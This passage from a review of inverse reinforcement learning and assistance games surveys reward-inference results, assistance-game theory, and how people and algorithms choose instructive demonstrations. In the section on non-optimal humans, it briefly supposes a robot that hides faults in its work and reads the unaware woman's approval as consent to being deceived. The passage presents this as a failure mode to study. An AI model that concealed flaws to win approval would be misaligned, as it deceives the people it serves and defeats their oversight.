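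Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result. They too assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her biases. A pair explains the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose the woman always goes to A. At least four pairs explain this:

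- She prefers A and chooses well.
- She wants nothing at all and goes to A mechanically.
- At every moment, her only goal is to do whatever her policy prescribes.
- She prefers B and always picks the option she likes least.

Every reward function can explain every policy, since a planner may produce the same policy whatever the reward. Observing the expert in more environments does not help, because a planner can account for her behaviour in those as well. Without further assumptions, any policy the learner adopts could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

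The usual remedy for such results is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program for a pair that explains the policy can also produce the policy itself, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The mechanical woman needs only the policy and a few extra symbols, which makes her one of the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a realistic pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

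The second step is a conjecture with a gap, because a realistic pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If people work by planning towards goals, the shortest program for the "mechanical" woman may contain her goals and her planner, plus a few symbols that hide them. The same argument could also be used against physics, since a bare list of all events explains the world as well as laws and initial conditions do, yet physicists have still found simple laws.

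The comparison with physics is limited, because a robot has to decide which part of its explanation to pursue and which to correct, while a physicist can predict events without deciding which part of the explanation is good. The shortest program for a human brain also may not divide into a goal and a planner at all. Even if the gap in the argument is real, the woman who prefers B and always chooses badly remains a problem, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a preference from its opposite.

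People also talk about their goals, but speaking is behaviour too, so the learner still needs an assumption about when people are sincere and well informed about themselves. When someone says "I should be exercising" while watching television, watching television seems to be the mistake, but that inference depends on the person meaning what they say and knowing what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann think reward inference may still be possible. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions and proposes looking for a minimal set to build into learners. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the possibility that the woman always picks what she likes least, but it would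 leave open how much of her behaviour is a mistake.

### How wrong models lead to wrong rewards

In practice, designers choose a model of the expert, and it is always partly wrong. Suppose B opened last week and the woman has not heard of it. The robot assumes she knows both cafés, sees her at A three times and becomes 95% sure she prefers A. It should have stayed at 50%. The robot makes the same error if B is closed whenever she goes out and it thinks B is open. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk.

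They also simulated a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise was very confident that she did not care about the task. A learner that allowed for procrastination never became confident of this. A learner can make such errors and still predict behaviour well. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly.

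*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effects of irrationality and of misunderstanding it on reward inference. In simulations, a learner that knew the person's bias could often infer the reward well, and some biases even helped. Assuming a Boltzmann expert in every case was much more harmful than the biases themselves. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they took a small nearby reward and missed a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner therefore inferred that the distant reward was not much larger.

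In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) derived exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each of the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward goes wrong. In a later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is worrying because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, better psychology can reduce the errors in the model but never remove them all. The model is also wrong when the learner thinks an expert is just doing the task but she is teaching.

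### What imperfect experts can still reveal

An expert's imperfections can be informative if the learner models them. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, consider someone who is still learning the task. Suppose she can press either of two buttons, each of which gives her an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A beginner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again reveals that she likes apples. But in a small grid world with 25 candidate rewards, a learner that assumed such a beginner was already an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above its prior of 4%. Modelling her as a beginner was usually enough for good inference, even when the learner was wrong about the details of how she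 learned.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from several experts, none of whom has to be good at the whole task. For each expert, the designer states an upper bound on how much reward she loses compared with optimal behaviour. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every expert stays within her bound, so adding an expert can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be close to optimal under the remaining rewards, even if no expert comes close to it herself, as long as the experts' strengths cover the task well enough.

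One test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each expert knew only one. The optimal policy under the inferred reward fell short of the best possible score by 0.389 with one expert and by 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy learner's shortfall stayed at about 0.55 because it treated the experts' shared ignorance as a preference. The new method also did better when a small language model learned to use arithmetic tools from experts who each knew one tool.

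These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the bounds are assumptions about how rational the experts are. A bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while loose bounds leave many possible rewards. A reward that values everything equally always remains possible. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues look for one that separates the experts as clearly as possible from a policy known to be worse.

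### Conservative and liberal learners

Since the inferred reward may be wrong, a designer has to decide how far to let the learner depart from the expert's behaviour. Christiano's conservative learner stays close to that behaviour, while his liberal learner pursues the goal it has inferred.

Suppose the woman goes to A on 73% of mornings, and let *x* be the share of mornings on which the robot goes there. The robot's average reward is 1 + *x* if she prefers A and 2 − *x* if she prefers B. A conservative robot has to do at least as well as she does in both cases. The first case requires *x* to be at least 0.73 and the second requires it to be at most 0.73, so the robot copies her frequencies exactly. A liberal robot that is convinced she prefers A goes there every day. It earns an average of 0.27 more per morning than she does if her visits to B were mistakes, and less than she does if she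 had good reasons for them.

The conservative approach needs no model of her mistakes, but it reproduces all of them. It also fails once A has closed, because no policy can then match what she achieved if she prefers A. In Arbital's discussion of the two approaches, Christiano prefers the conservative learner for tasks where he does not trust the inferred values as a basis for judging unfamiliar behaviour. This limits the learner to tasks that a person can already do in much the same way. He suggests that learners could exceed human ability by imitating a person who works with AI assistants that were themselves trained by imitation.

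The guarantee is easiest to get for whole runs. A classifier may be able to tell a winning game of chess from a losing one, and so force the learner to win as often as the expert, even if it can't tell a good move from a bad one. Christiano proposes that experts explain each step as well as demonstrate it. He also describes compromises between the two approaches, such as a learner that must perform well under each of many models of the expert's preferences and limitations.

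### Learning goals in order to learn policies

Learning goals can also help a learner that is not supposed to pursue them directly. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* considers an agent that takes whatever action its overseer would approve of most. Many researchers had objected to Christiano that goals are easier to learn than good actions, and he replies that such an agent can learn goals too. For example, someone who had to win the approval of alien overseers could watch them, infer what they value and help them get it.

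Approval is harder to collect than ordinary observations of behaviour, but the agent may not need much of it. The agent could use a few examples to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants, and learn from the rest of her behaviour which outcomes those are. It is harder to answer the objection that approval limits the agent to what the overseer can judge. Christiano again proposes giving her AI assistance, which works only if she and her assistants together can evaluate what the agent does. He thinks reward inference might offer another way to exceed human ability, by separating the rational part of a person's decisions from the rest, but considers this unproven.

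The advantage of the indirect route is that the agent can treat the inferred reward as an approximation. Suppose A triples its prices after the recordings end. A robot that maximises the reward it inferred from the woman's visits will keep going there if that reward leaves out the price. A robot trained on approval can go to B instead, if it can predict that she would object to the bill.

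## What should an expert demonstrate when it wants the learner to do well?

The expert can choose which demonstrations the learner sees. To choose well, she has to estimate L(*d*), the value to her of what the learner will do after seeing demonstration *d*. This value depends on how the learner interprets the demonstration, and the learner's best interpretation depends on how she chooses demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat her choice and the learner's interpretation as parts of one game.

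### The assistance game

An assistance game has world states, actions for the human, actions for the robot, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both actions. It also has a set of possible reward parameters θ, a reward function that depends on θ, a prior over θ and the starting state, and a discount factor. The starting state and θ are drawn from the prior, which both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

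The reward has no term for teaching or learning. The human teaches if a better-informed robot will increase her reward by more than the lesson reduces it, and the robot attends to her actions for the same reason.

A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Finding one is extremely hard in general when two players have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the task to a problem for a single imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to her private θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from what she does. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see the whole state.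 The coordinator knows no more about θ than the robot does, so the robot's current belief about θ is all the two players need to remember of the past.

Apprenticeship learning, with its learning phase and deployment phase, is a special case of this game.

### Why the robot acts on its average estimate

In deployment the robot gets no new evidence about the reward, so its belief *b* stays fixed. The value of a plan is then the average of its values under each possible θ, weighted by the robot's belief. If the reward is linear in θ, this equals the value of the plan at the average θ:

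Σ *b*(θ) · V(plan; θ) = V(plan; θ̄), where θ̄ = Σ *b*(θ) · θ.

The robot therefore does best if it plans as though the average θ were the true one. This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average reward function. If the reward is not linear in θ, the robot has to average the rewards instead of the parameters.

The robot's plan at this stage depends on the average value of θ under its beliefs, not on how uncertain it is. A robot that is certain θ is 0.5 will act the same as one that considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A lesson is useful to the human only if it moves that average far enough to change the robot's plan.

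### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She acts once, making two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once, making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

A literal expert considers only the value of her own two items, which is 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each and 2θ for two paperclips. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices are equally good, and the example assumes that she makes one of each.

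If a robot that expects a literal expert sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind are worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

A human who foresees this is really choosing between three totals:

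| She makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples if 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), or equivalently if θ is above 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips if θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. She should make one of each when θ is between these two values.

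Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by teaching. In return, she gains 4.1 from the robot's work, because it makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

The robot has no reason to change its policy if it finds out that she is teaching. Two staples now mean θ is below 0.446, with an average of about 0.22, so staples are still best. One of each means θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the average is still 0.5. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. This proves that literal behaviour is not always the human's best response, even to a robot that expects it.

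However, teaching adds little in this game. With a literal expert, the pair earns 69 on average. θ falls in the range where she should teach about 11% of the time, and teaching then gains 2.5 on average, so it adds 25/92 (about 0.27) overall. Even a robot that knew θ would add only 0.28. The gain is small because the robot usually makes the right thing after a literal demonstration. The theorem shows that teaching can increase the reward, but not that the increase is large.

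### Showing the robot around a map

Literal demonstrations are less useful when the robot will later face situations that the expert never visits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid. Each square's reward depended on its distance from certain points on the map, with one feature for each point. For the first half of the time, an expert steered the robot, starting from the middle of the map. The robot then inferred the reward with the maximum-entropy method and acted alone from a random new starting square.

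The literal expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. For comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote an instructive expert that plans in two steps:

1. It calculates φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect on average from an expert with reward weights θ.
2. It chooses the path τ that maximises θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖², where φ(τ) is the path's own feature totals.

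The first term is the reward along the path, and the second penalises totals that would mislead the robot. The number η determines how much reward the expert will give up to teach. Matching the totals works because the robot infers a reward that would explain them. On a map with two good areas, the instructive expert visited both, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much closer to the true ones.

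*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the two experts on 500 randomly chosen reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features. Regret is how much less reward the robot earns than a robot that knows the true reward function. Instructive demonstrations reduced regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. So instructive demonstrations can greatly improve what the robot does even if it doesn't learn exactly what the human wants.

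These gains are much larger than those in the paperclip game, but both experts were computer programs, and the instructive one was programmed using knowledge of how the robot would interpret its demonstrations. A person would have to guess this and may teach quite differently.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the expert's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from demonstrations. If it expects perfection, many rewards predict the same path and the expert can't show which is right. For example, suppose one café is worth 10 to the woman and another is worth either 9 or 1. A perfect expert always goes to the better café, so her visits don't show whether the other is worth 9 or 1. A Boltzmann expert with a temperature of 1 goes to the other café on 27% of mornings if it is worth 9, and almost never if it is worth 1. If the robot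 expects this kind of noise, she can show how good the second café is by how often she goes there.

### When the robot expects a lesson

A robot that knows the human is teaching can learn more from the same actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) studies a game in which a human and a robot cook together. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat. Soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Only the human knows which dish she wants. At each step, both players add an ingredient or wait, and they earn a reward of 1 if they make the right dish.

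The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A literal human who wants soup might add any of the three ingredients, so if she adds bread, the robot still doesn't know what she wants. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but the robot knows that she would have added tomatoes for soup, so it infers that she wants a sandwich. In tests with various numbers of recipes, pairs that followed the optimal solution always made the right dish, while a literal human paired with a robot that expected a literal human failed up to half the time.

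A literal interpretation can leave the human with no way to get what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. One block already stands on another. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last.

Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives this shape a probability of only 20%. She puts a block at the side. A literal expert who wanted her shape would always do this, and one who wanted the other shape would do it half the time, since the order doesn't matter. The odds therefore double from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the shape would already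 have been wrong. Neither placement gets her the shape she wants whenever the robot's prior for it is below one third, however rational the robot assumes she is.

A robot that expects a lesson concludes instead that she wants both blocks at the side. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear with no extra effort by starting with the top block.

The robot can work this out in one round by calculating the human's best response to a literal robot, then its own best response to that human. The imagined literal robot has to make occasional mistakes. Otherwise, a human who wants both blocks at the side would get the wrong shape whatever she did, and would have no reason to prefer one action over the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own actions that signal it and signalling leaves the human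 no worse off. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because three possible demonstrations can't distinguish every value of θ.

### Agreeing on what a demonstration means

The coordinator gives both players their policies in advance, but nobody can program a person this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this and left the coordination problem to future work.

In the 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell proves that two players can get stuck with a bad pair of policies that neither can improve alone. In the example, the robot will later have to choose between an area with lava and one without, and it doesn't know whether the human likes or hates lava. She gives her demonstration where there is no lava and two routes are equally good. If she picks a route at random and the robot infers nothing from her choice, neither can do better by changing alone. They would do better with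 a code, such as taking the left route if she likes lava and the right if she hates it. The reverse code would work just as well, but if she uses one code and the robot uses the other, it will do the opposite of what she wants.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that such analysis of mutual best responses should be used "carefully". It is mainly useful for showing what cannot work. If the robot is still uncertain under the best possible pair of policies, the players need more interaction before deployment. Hadfield-Menell also described a trade-off between codes and imitation. A code can convey almost any preference, but there is no limit to the damage if the players misunderstand each other. Imitation conveys less but is more robust, since it relies only on people roughly doing what they want.

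One reply to the coordination objection is that most demonstrations are also part of the task, which limits what they can sensibly mean. Tomatoes, for example, suggest soup because they go into soup. Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's expectations are wrong, using four recipes and robots trained with different models of the human. When the human taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time on average, even with some noise in her actions. When she acted literally, they made it about 70% of the time without noise and 40% with it.

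Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that literal behaviour gives both players a natural starting point for deriving the same code, just as two people who forgot to agree on a time might both turn up at noon. They also argue that a robot that expects to be taught gives the human more control, whether or not she means to teach, because it responds more strongly to what she does. That helps only if she knows what it will infer from her actions. In the block example, a literal human who wants one block at the side and one on top will start with the side block half the time. When she does, the robot that expects to be taught will confidently build the wrong shape, whereas a literal robot with the same 20% prior would build the right one.

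Players who meet repeatedly can also learn a code as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms for this with a performance guarantee. The human's preference may change from round to round. Her algorithm calculates a good pair of policies, one for each player, then follows hers and rarely changes it. The assistant uses trial and error to find a good response to each of her actions, and adapts when her policy changes. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP.

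This shows that two cooperative players don't need to agree on everything beforehand. But the assistant has to see the reward after every round, which a household robot usually can't do, and the human has to follow an algorithm too.

### People who do not play optimally

In the solution to the game, the human always takes her best available action, and the robot interprets her behaviour on that assumption. A robot that makes the same assumption about a real person can draw the wrong conclusion from behaviour it could have predicted.

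Suppose the woman would love an espresso but can't work the machine unless the robot shows her how. The robot assumes she is an optimal player, who would already know how to use it, so when she makes instant coffee, it concludes that she doesn't want espresso. If a lesson would take even a little of its time, the robot never gives her one and never learns that she would love an espresso.

It's more worrying if the robot can hide faults in its work. An optimal player who minded being deceived would reject the work whenever it was faulty. The woman approves it because she doesn't notice the faults, and the robot takes her approval as evidence that she doesn't mind being deceived.

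Malik and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their method allows for an imperfect human if there is a known rule, such as the Boltzmann formula, for how likely she is to take each action given its value, including the value of what the robot will do next. The method can handle random slips, but not someone who is wrong about the values themselves, like the woman with the espresso machine.

The basic game also assumes that the human knows her own reward, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis examines what happens if she doesn't. Suppose she would like only one of coffee and tea but has tried neither. The right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and making a drink herself lowers her reward by 0.1. If the robot watches her first choice and then makes that drink every day, she gets 0.5 a day on average, because that choice was a guess. Without any help, she would soon find out what she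 likes and get 0.9 a day. She can't teach the robot what she likes until she knows it herself, so the best robot makes her a drink on the first day to help her find out, watches which one she makes on the second, and serves that from then on. She then gets 1 a day.

Even a perfect teacher can't convey a reward that the robot's prior rules out. Hadfield-Menell's example in the interview is Facebook, whose systems can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret it. If the robot's features don't include regret, no demonstration can teach it to take regret into account.

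### Computing a solution

The coordinator's problem quickly becomes too large because it has to choose a complete rule for the human at every step. With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| possible rewards, it has

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

options. If human and robot have four actions each, there are 64 options with two recipes and 16,384 with six.

Malik and colleagues sped up the planning by calculating the human's best action for each recipe directly, instead of trying every rule. They can do this because the human knows which dish she wants, and because the planner works backwards from the end of the game, so each plan it considers for the robot already specifies how the robot would respond to each human action. The planner then has to search only the robot's own actions, which reduces the number of options from 16,384 to four. In a version with two ingredients, the older method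 took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.07, 0.11 and 0.16 seconds.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game than these, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a world like Minecraft's. The assistant can't see the plan of the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

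An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. The reward also depended on what the human did, and even sensible guesses about the plan were often wrong. The assistant mainly learned that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it built almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next moves, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and choose what to do. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

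Training the assistant requires a model of the human. Models that simply maximise reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that copied recordings of people predicted actions much better but built too slowly, apparently because their errors compounded. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results by combining copying with planning.

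An assistant trained with this combined model saved the simulated human about 65 of 245 actions. One that had learned by copying a human helper saved only four or five. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

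These results largely answer the objection that assistance games are too hard to compute, but only for the assistant's half of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the model of the human first, then trained an assistant to respond to it. They didn't calculate what the human should do to teach the assistant. Any teaching came from the recordings, half of which showed people building with a human helper.

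Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with messages as actions and another language model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to such conversations. Its assistant also plans using a fixed model of the user, a language model given the user's goal in its prompt.

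## How do people demonstrate when they are teaching, and should a learner allow for it?

People behave differently when they teach, as the instructive expert does in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, but unlike that expert, they have to guess what an observer will conclude. A cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken may make sure he sees her wash her hands, so that he learns to keep raw chicken away from other food. A robot watching her may draw different conclusions depending on whether it assumes she is teaching or just cooking.

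### Doing, observing and showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe teaching with three linked probabilities. The first two come from Bayesian reward inference. "Doing" is the probability that a Boltzmann expert with reward function *R* produces the demonstration *d*:

P_doing(*d* | *R*) = Π P(*a* | *s*, *R*).

"Observing" is the conclusion of someone who watches her and expects such an expert:

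P_observing(*R* | *d*) ∝ P_doing(*d* | *R*) · P(*R*).

"Showing" is the behaviour of a teacher who anticipates this conclusion:

P_showing(*d* | *R*) = P_observing(*R* | *d*)^α / Σ P_observing(*R* | *d′*)^α.

The sum runs over all the demonstrations *d′* she could give. The number α determines how strongly she favors the clearest one. When α is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she always gives the demonstration that makes the observer most confident of the truth.

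Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example that fits these formulas. A robot watches a woman cross a park. It knows that she may always walk on the pavement, and it considers it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a literal walker doesn't mind which way she goes and takes the grass half the time. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. An observer who sees her on the grass knows that it is allowed. If the observer sees her on the pavement, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to

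(½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · 1) = 1/3.

A teacher who knows that the grass is allowed compares what the learner would conclude from each path. The learner would give the truth a probability of 1 if she walked on the grass and 1/3 if she walked on the pavement. With α = 1, she takes the grass with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. With α = 2, the probability is 90%, and it approaches 100% as α grows.

The formula for showing leaves out what the demonstration costs the teacher. It therefore predicts that she will sometimes walk in circles if this makes her goal clearer. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, later described a demonstrator who plans for both the task and the observer's beliefs, like a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to tie them. In the version that Milli and Dragan use, the teacher's reward at each step is

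*r* + κ · (*b*_new − *b*_old),

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *b* is the probability that a literal observer gives to the true reward function, before and after the step. The number κ determines how much she cares about teaching.

### What people do when they teach

Ho and colleagues tested their model in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Sixty people took part in the first, and the researchers excluded one because of missing data. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group knew which goal held the reward and earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group had to show a partner where the reward was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did.

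Some routes show the goal more clearly than others, even though every route reveals it once the teacher arrives. For example, a participant could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is better evidence of that goal, because someone heading for a different goal would also start by going right. Ho and colleagues prove for a small grid with two goals that their teacher prefers the clearer route even when both routes are equally quick.

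People did the same. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teaching group took the clearer approach an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the teaching group swerved from side to side more often on the way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. The model evidently leaves out some of the ways people teach.

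The second experiment, with 58 participants after two exclusions, looked at rewards that a learner could apply elsewhere. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile was the goal. All participants knew which colours were safe, and they all earned points for their own moves. Those in the teaching group also knew that another person would watch them and then move around a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's own bonus.

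People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while the teachers visited a wider range of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when white ones were available. The teachers also went back and forth between safe colours, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. More noise could not explain these differences, because the teaching model matched the teachers' behaviour better than an ordinary planner did, even when the planner's noise level was fitted to the data.

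The two groups earned about the same number of points for their own moves. Steps on safe tiles didn't lose points, so people could teach and still earn almost as much. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when it barely reduces their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to do it.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard reward-inference algorithm, which finds the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The algorithm is designed for experts who are simply doing the task, not teaching it. Its estimates were still closer to the true rewards when it learned from the teachers, so a learner can benefit from teaching without allowing for it.

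### Algorithms that choose demonstrations

If a teacher knows exactly how the learner draws its conclusions, a computer can search for the best lesson. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, consider a learner that takes each action in a demonstration to be at least as good as the alternatives. If the expert takes action *a* in state *s* when she could have taken *b*, the learner keeps only the reward weights *w* for which

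*w* · (μ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0,

where μ(*s*, *a*) stands for the feature counts that follow if she takes *a* first and then acts optimally. The algorithm estimates how many possible weights each demonstration would leave, picks the one that leaves the fewest, and repeats.

In one task, a robot has to reach a target by a short route over dark ground or a long one over light ground, and dark ground uses much more battery. The algorithm starts its demonstration at the point where the long route is only just worth taking. The learner can infer much more about how much battery dark ground uses from this than from a demonstration that starts where one route is obviously better. Across four navigation tasks, learners needed 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points to do about as well as they did with the algorithm's demonstrations.

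Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this algorithm often stops too early. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions, the learner infers that their values are exactly equal. This restricts the remaining weights to a slice with zero volume, so the algorithm calculates zero remaining uncertainty, even though the slice may still contain many different rewards.

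Brown and Niekum instead list the inequalities that together guarantee the right policy and drop the redundant ones. They then repeatedly pick the demonstration that adds the most missing inequalities, until none are missing. On random grids with eight features, their method chose 17 state-action pairs on average, and learners then picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The earlier method chose five to eight pairs, and learners picked a wrong action in 19–31% of states. It also took between nine minutes and almost three hours, while the new method took one second.

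Both algorithms demonstrate optimal behaviour and choose only which part of it to show. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Learner-aware Teaching*, show that this can be a mistake if the learner has constraints of its own. In their example, collecting a star is worth 1 and collecting a plus is worth 0.9. The learner avoids green markers, and there are some near the stars. If the teacher shows the learner how to collect stars, it imitates her as closely as its constraint permits and ends up with less reward than if she had shown it how to collect pluses. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a similar example with a learner that observes only some of the features that matter.

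A teacher can also adjust her lessons as she goes. A driving instructor who notices that a pupil can't reverse into a parking space will demonstrate that next. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) built algorithms that choose each demonstration based on the learner's current policy. In a driving simulator, learners taught this way improved much faster than learners given random demonstrations. A teaching algorithm with only a rough estimate of the learner's policy did almost as well as one with full knowledge of how the learner worked.

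People rarely find the best lesson on their own. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 people to choose demonstrations for the four navigation tasks and offered $4 to whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples. Participants chose only where each demonstration started, and the computer filled in the optimal path. Five of the 40 found an optimal set. Some wrongly assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started very close to the goal. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, also found that people given no instructions fell short of the optimal strategy in several ways when they taught a robot a concept.

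### Learners that expect to be taught

If a friend tells you "I ate some of the pizza", you assume some is left. The sentence would also be true if your friend had eaten the whole pizza, but then they would have said "all". Linguists call this reasoning pragmatic inference. It relies on what a helpful speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

A robot in the park can reason in the same way. If the grass were allowed, a teacher would probably have walked on it to show this. In Milli and Dragan's example, the teacher always does so. If a robot expects this and sees her on the pavement, its probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0, while a literal robot's falls to 1/3. For a less strict teacher with α = 1, who takes the pavement a quarter of the time when the grass is allowed, the correct probability would be 1/5.

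Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), showed people recordings of demonstrators who were either doing a task or teaching it. They told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate and others that the demonstrator was not. Observers learned more when the demonstrator meant to teach, and also when they took the behaviour as teaching.

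Brown and Niekum built a learner that draws such inferences. It looks for a reward function that explains why the teacher's actions were good and also why they were a good lesson. It gives a set of demonstrations *D* a likelihood of

P(*D* | *R*) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(*D*, *R*)) · Π P(*a* | *s*, *R*).

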